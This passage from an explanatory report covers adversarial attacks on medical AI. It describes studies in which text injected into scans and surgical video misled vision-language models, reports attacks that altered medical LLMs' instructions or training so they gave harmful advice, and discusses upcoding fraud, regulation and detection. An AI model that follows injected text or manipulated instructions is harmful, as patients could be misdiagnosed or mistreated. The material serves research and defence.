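This attack requires much less access than the CT attack. An outside clinic that sends a scan on a disc or a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer could add the text. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or a substitute model. Telling the model to behave ethically reduced the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but it did not protect the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the answer did not protect them either.

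Every image in that test showed cancer, so the results cannot show whether false text would make a model report disease in a healthy patient. A follow-up on surgical video tested errors in both directions. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 short clips and tasks such as finding a forgotten sponge or judging the surgeon's skill. The models were right 65% to 80% of the time without false text, and 16% to 50% of the time when it stayed on the screen throughout.

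A false "no bleeding" message reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 100% to 77%. The opposite message reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. These results rest on ten clips of each kind. Text that resembled the display of a medical device usually reduced accuracy less than a conspicuous message did, but it worked equally well on OpenAI's o4-mini-high. To try this in an operating theatre, someone would have to tamper with the connection between the camera and the model. All these models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be less vulnerable.

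Language models that advise on treatment have similar weaknesses, but the best-known tests assume an attacker who can alter the system itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes attempts to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe more ibuprofen and order unnecessary scans, using 1,200 patient notes. The researchers rewrote the operator's instructions or retrained the model and left the patient notes unchanged, which is closer to sabotage than to evasion. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. It names drug companies and health care providers among those who might benefit from such manipulation.

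### Inflated diagnosis codes

None of these studies reports a confirmed attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use, and MITRE's register contains none. Raff and colleagues also refer to a "lack of observed adversarial attacks in the wild". False billing, however, is common and well documented. In upcoding, a provider or insurer reports a more serious diagnosis or a more expensive procedure than the facts justify.

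Insurers can gain from extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public health programme for older people. The government pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member and adds to it for certain recorded diagnoses. If the basic payment were $1,000 a month and one extra diagnosis raised it by 30%, adding that diagnosis to the records of 10,000 members would bring in an extra $36 million a year.

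In 2023, the insurer Cigna agreed to pay about $172 million to settle claims by the US Department of Justice that it had submitted false diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage members. According to the department, some codes were based only on home visits that did not include the tests or scans needed for a reliable diagnosis. The settlement did not establish that Cigna was liable.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on payment software. Like an attacker, the biller chooses the input to get a favourable answer from an automated process, and can learn from which claims the insurer pays. Each code may be true, while the combination brings an unusually high payment. A spammer does something similar by adding innocent words to a message.

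A payment formula is usually a fixed set of rules that calculates the correct amount for the codes it receives. If the codes are false, the error is in the record, and a robust model would calculate the same payment. Upcoding becomes evasion of machine learning only if the insurer also uses a learned model to flag suspicious claims and the biller words the claims to get past it. Fraud totals don't measure how often this happens. The estimate that Finlayson and colleagues cite, up to $272 billion in 2011, covers all kinds of medical fraud.

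### Is it easier to alter the record?

Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would bother to attack a diagnostic model. They argue that altering a scan undetected takes considerably more effort than changing the medical record to the same effect. An intruder in a hospital's network could replace "benign" with "malignant" in a report. The Cigna allegations fit this argument, since they involved unsupported entries in records and no altered images.

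The objection is strong but not conclusive when an intruder wants to harm a patient. If the intruder alters the report, a surgeon who opens the scan before operating may notice that the two disagree. If the intruder alters the scan before the radiologist reads it, as Mirsky and colleagues describe, the radiologist bases the report on the false image, so the two agree.

The objection is weaker for billing fraud. The dermatologist in the earlier example already has the photograph, so they don't have to break into anything. If the insurer's model reads the photograph, the dermatologist needs an image that supports the claim, because a false entry in the notes is not enough. Altering the image leaves the rest of the patient's record intact. Raff and colleagues also treat the medical attack as requiring complete knowledge of the model, but the transfer experiments suggest that partial knowledge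 can be enough, at least when the attacker guesses the design correctly.

The risk of altered images therefore depends largely on how insurers check claims. As long as they rely on codes and written notes, lying in the record is easier than altering an image. Fraudsters have a reason to alter images once approval depends on a model's reading of them. Some US dental insurers already use AI to read the X-rays that dentists send with their claims, so this incentive already exists. Even then, a dishonest dentist may find it easier to send another patient's X-ray, unless the insurer checks for reused images.

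### What device regulators ask for

In their 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that regulators assess how well a medical device resists adversarial attacks before approving it. US rules have moved partly in that direction. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA listed evasion, poisoning and model theft among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider. The draft set no maximum success rate for attacks.

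In the EU, the AI Act's duty to resist manipulation also covers AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. These duties were originally due in August 2027, a year after those for credit scoring. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, says the Act also brings new obligations on human oversight and on monitoring devices after sale. It notes that the research literature describes security standards for medical imaging inconsistently.

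Medical device rules may not cover the models that fraudsters have the clearest reason to attack. The US legal definition of a medical device excludes software that handles a health care facility's claims and billing records. An insurer's model for checking claims would probably fall outside the definition too, because its purpose is to decide on payment, not treatment.

### Errors without an attacker

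Some of the models in these studies made many mistakes even without an attack. The mammogram model that Zhou and colleagues attacked missed 30 of 74 cancers before the attack. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, another 2026 review, cites a test in which 258 of 412 answers from GPT-4V, by now an old model, described findings that were not in the image.

Deployed products also fail, often because the patients, equipment or working habits at a new hospital differ from those in the training data. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records company Epic had developed the model. Across about 38,000 hospital stays, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Its overall accuracy was well below what Epic had reported.

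In an invented example, a model that is 95% accurate makes 50,000 errors in a million scans. If attackers altered one scan in 10,000 and succeeded 70% of the time, they would add about 70 errors. A robust model that was one percentage point less accurate would prevent those 70 but make roughly 10,000 extra errors. By the break-even formula, the robust model would be worth using only if a successful attack did about 140 times as much harm as an ordinary error. Finlayson and colleagues regard this as an ethical problem because the extra errors would affect patients whose scans nobody had altered.

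Hospitals can find many ordinary errors, and any invisible change that misled only the model, by having a radiologist reread a random sample of scans without seeing the model's answer. To find a fake tumour, the hospital would also have to compare each sampled scan with a hash or copy that the scanner stored when it took the image.
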